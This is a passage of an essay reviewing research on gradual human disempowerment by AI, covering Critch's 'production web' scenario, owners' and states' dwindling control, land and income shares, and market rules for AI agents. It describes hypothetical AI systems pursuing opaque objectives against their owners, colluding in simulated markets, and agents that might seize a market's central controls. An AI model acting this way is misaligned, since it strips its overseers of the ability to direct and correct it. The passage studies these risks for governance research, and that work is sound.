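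Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, put competition at the centre of his version, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Applied to a bicycle maker and its suppliers, his steps would look like this:

1. The bicycle company buys software that advises its managers. The advice is good, so the managers let the software direct the staff. Competitors that don't do the same fall behind.
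2. The aluminium smelter and the shipping firm buy similar software. Their systems agree on prices and deliveries in seconds. A tyre maker whose salespeople reply the next morning loses its orders.
3. The software learns to write and improve software. Robots and AIs replace the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for the new volume of trade, so the companies use a digital currency of their own. Regulators lose the payment records that they used to inspect.
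5. Bicycles become very cheap. Critics can't easily win in court, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers are worse off. Even the directors can't tell whether the company is serving people or merely keeping them happy.
6. The smelter finds that other automated companies pay more for its metal than bicycle buyers do. People want to change course but now depend on the same network for food and power.
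7. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same result. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed. Governments in that version demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the factories, and the strict countries relax theirs. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if the person at the front wanders off. Persuading one bicycle company to keep its managers would only send its customers to a competitor.

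The last two steps are the least convincing. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would not let them run out of water, and the AI could warn them long before that. Critch says the companies' real objectives are opaque and came from training on what was productive early on, so part of the disaster comes from ordinary misalignment. Competition could still make the misalignment worse. For example, a board might cancel its regular meetings because every other board had, even if it knew the meetings kept the AI closer to its wishes.

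Whether competition would force firms to abandon people depends on how much people slow a firm's growth. Suppose automated firms grow by 20% a year. A firm that pays its owners 1% of its capital every year grows by 19% instead, and after 20 years it is 85% as large as a competitor that pays nothing. If a firm grows by only 10% a year because it waits for human approval, it ends up 18% as large. Competition therefore threatens people's role in decisions much more than their income from dividends.

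### What owners can control

An economist could reply that a company with no human employees still has human owners. Shareholders can replace the board, and the board can replace the AI. But like income from property, this control protects only people who own something, and it works only if they understand what they are approving.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an old distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. Suppose an AI examines 400 suppliers and shows a manager the best three. She makes the final choice, but the AI has already ruled out the other 397. She can ask to see them, and her company can change how much the AI decides. Those powers are valuable if she still understands the business.

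People who oversee an AI may gradually lose the ability to understand its work. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital in which junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI's annotations while senior ones get out of practice. Both become worse at catching the AI's errors. The AI then learns from their approval, so its mistakes begin to look like agreement between expert and machine. The researchers compare this to the real case of pilots who lose flying skills by relying on autopilot.

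Owners can also lose power when the source of wealth changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost influence to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families still stayed rich for generations. The example is therefore good evidence that owners can lose political power during rapid growth, but much weaker evidence that they will become poor.

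### What a state still needs from its citizens

Voters could tax AI companies and require human control of important decisions. The argument that states listen only to people they need has exceptions. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend large sums on them because they vote. Being needed also helps people only if they can organise and refuse to work. Slave plantations depended completely on the people they enslaved, yet treated them terribly.

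States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing test of this argument, and their record is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Kuwait funds generous benefits with oil money, but its emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Both cases suggest a government can treat its citizens well without needing much of their money, though Kuwait's citizens had less protection when the ruler wanted more power. Neither country tests the whole argument, because both still need people to run the administration and serve in the army.

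A state with AI officials, AI soldiers and revenue from AI companies would need little from its citizens except their consent. It could keep holding elections out of habit or principle, and a good constitution might last a long time. But pensioners today can rely on their votes partly because human officials count them and human soldiers accept the result. If AIs held those jobs, a government that ignored an election would face much less resistance.

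*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a real weakness, because people who lost their jobs would still have their votes for some years and every reason to use them. Public hostility to data centres already worries Anthropic. A painful transition might therefore provoke a correction. A comfortable transition is more dangerous, because living standards would rise every year and few people would see any reason to object until their objections no longer counted.

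### A small share of a very large economy

A small share of income could be more than enough for people if the economy grew much larger. If it grew a thousandfold and people's share fell to 1%, their total income would still be ten times what it is today. They would be able to buy much more of the things that AI makes cheaply, such as medicines and entertainment.

Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person. If people and AIs spent the same fraction of their incomes on land, people with 1% of all income could afford 1% of the farmland, or 60 square metres each. If people instead spent half their income on land and AIs spent 1%, people could keep about a third of the farmland. So the reply works if AIs have little use for land, and fails if they want to cover it with solar panels and data centres. People could reserve farmland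 by law, but that again requires a government that acts on their wishes.

Wealth also doesn't resolve the concern about control, because people can live very well in a society whose direction they can't change. Hanson and Barnett largely accept that outcome, so they disagree here with Kulveit and colleagues about what people should want as well as what will happen.

### How much people have already handed over

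The best evidence from 2026 concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses many real conversations with AI assistants. It found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, such as what to say to someone, and users apparently following them word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority over them. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time. The cause is unclear, and could be a change in who uses the assistants or who sends feedback.

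Such conversations reveal little about whether companies and governments are handing decisions to AI. Business use of AI still falls at weekends, according to Ramp's figures, which suggests that people start most of the work. But a manager who starts a task can then accept whatever the AI recommends.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, the amount AIs spend without supervision, and the share of national output that comes from AI, counted separately from labour and other capital. They would also track whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. These measures would be more informative than the number of firms that use AI, because a firm can use AI heavily while people still make all its decisions.

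### Rules for markets of AI agents

Five researchers at Google DeepMind are more hopeful about a world of many AIs. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that human-level general AI may first appear as a network of specialised agents that hire one another, with no single agent able to do everything. They think this could be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because regulators can observe and restrict dealings between agents even if they can't understand an agent's thoughts. Their main proposal is to have agents trade inside a controlled market with rules such as these:

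| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every agent has a secure digital identity tied to a legal owner | Someone is answerable for what it does |
| Agents deposit a bond before risky work and lose it if they cheat | Cheating costs money |
| Trading slows or stops when activity becomes abnormal | One failure doesn't set off many others |
| Agents pay for burdens they put on others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text | Prices include harm to third parties |
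| Limits apply to any agent or group that gathers too much computing power | No group becomes too strong to restrain |

These rules, including the bond, depend heavily on detecting cheating. If an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating and inspectors catch half of all cheats, a $10,000 bond removes the expected profit. If they catch only one in five, the bond has to be $40,000. Tomašev and colleagues would let an independent AI judge whether an agent had cheated. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests this is risky, because its AI inspector tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

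*Institutional AI* (2026) tested enforcement in simulated markets in which language models chose how much to produce. It graded collusion in tiers and ran 90 simulations under each set of rules. Giving the models a written constitution barely changed the average tier, which was 3.10 with no rules and 3.02 with the constitution. A system that imposed warnings, fines and suspensions lowered it to 1.82. This is encouraging evidence that penalties work on AI agents even when instructions don't, but some collusion remained, and simulated companies, unlike real ones, can't lobby the regulator or move abroad.

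*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, acknowledges that many of its measures don't yet exist in practice. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified agents. People asked to approve every important action could face more requests than they can read. Whoever runs the market's central controls would be a tempting target for powerful people or for the agents themselves. The paper also notes that a market completely isolated from the real economy would be useless, but any connection between them could let a crisis spread.

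Trivedi and colleagues also want designed institutions, and they reject the idea that competition alone will produce cooperative AIs. The threat of punishment sustains cooperation only if the parties can recognise a cheat, but AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and developers can retrain them or release them under another name. Damage may also build up before anyone can correct it. They propose testing AIs against people and programs that adapt to them. Their case is strong, but it rests mostly on theory and on examples of markets going wrong.

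Most of these rules target agents that cheat, collude or grow too powerful. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every agent obeys the rules, so preventing it requires additional measures. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to measure how AI affects people's skills and to favour tools that give people more options rather than tools that decide for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, and giving people AI representatives that can argue for their interests at the speed of other AIs. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

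If all power companies had to keep enough engineers to run the grid by hand, none would lose customers by paying for the training. Armies would find a rule like this harder to keep, because a general who waits for human approval has to worry that the enemy won't wait.
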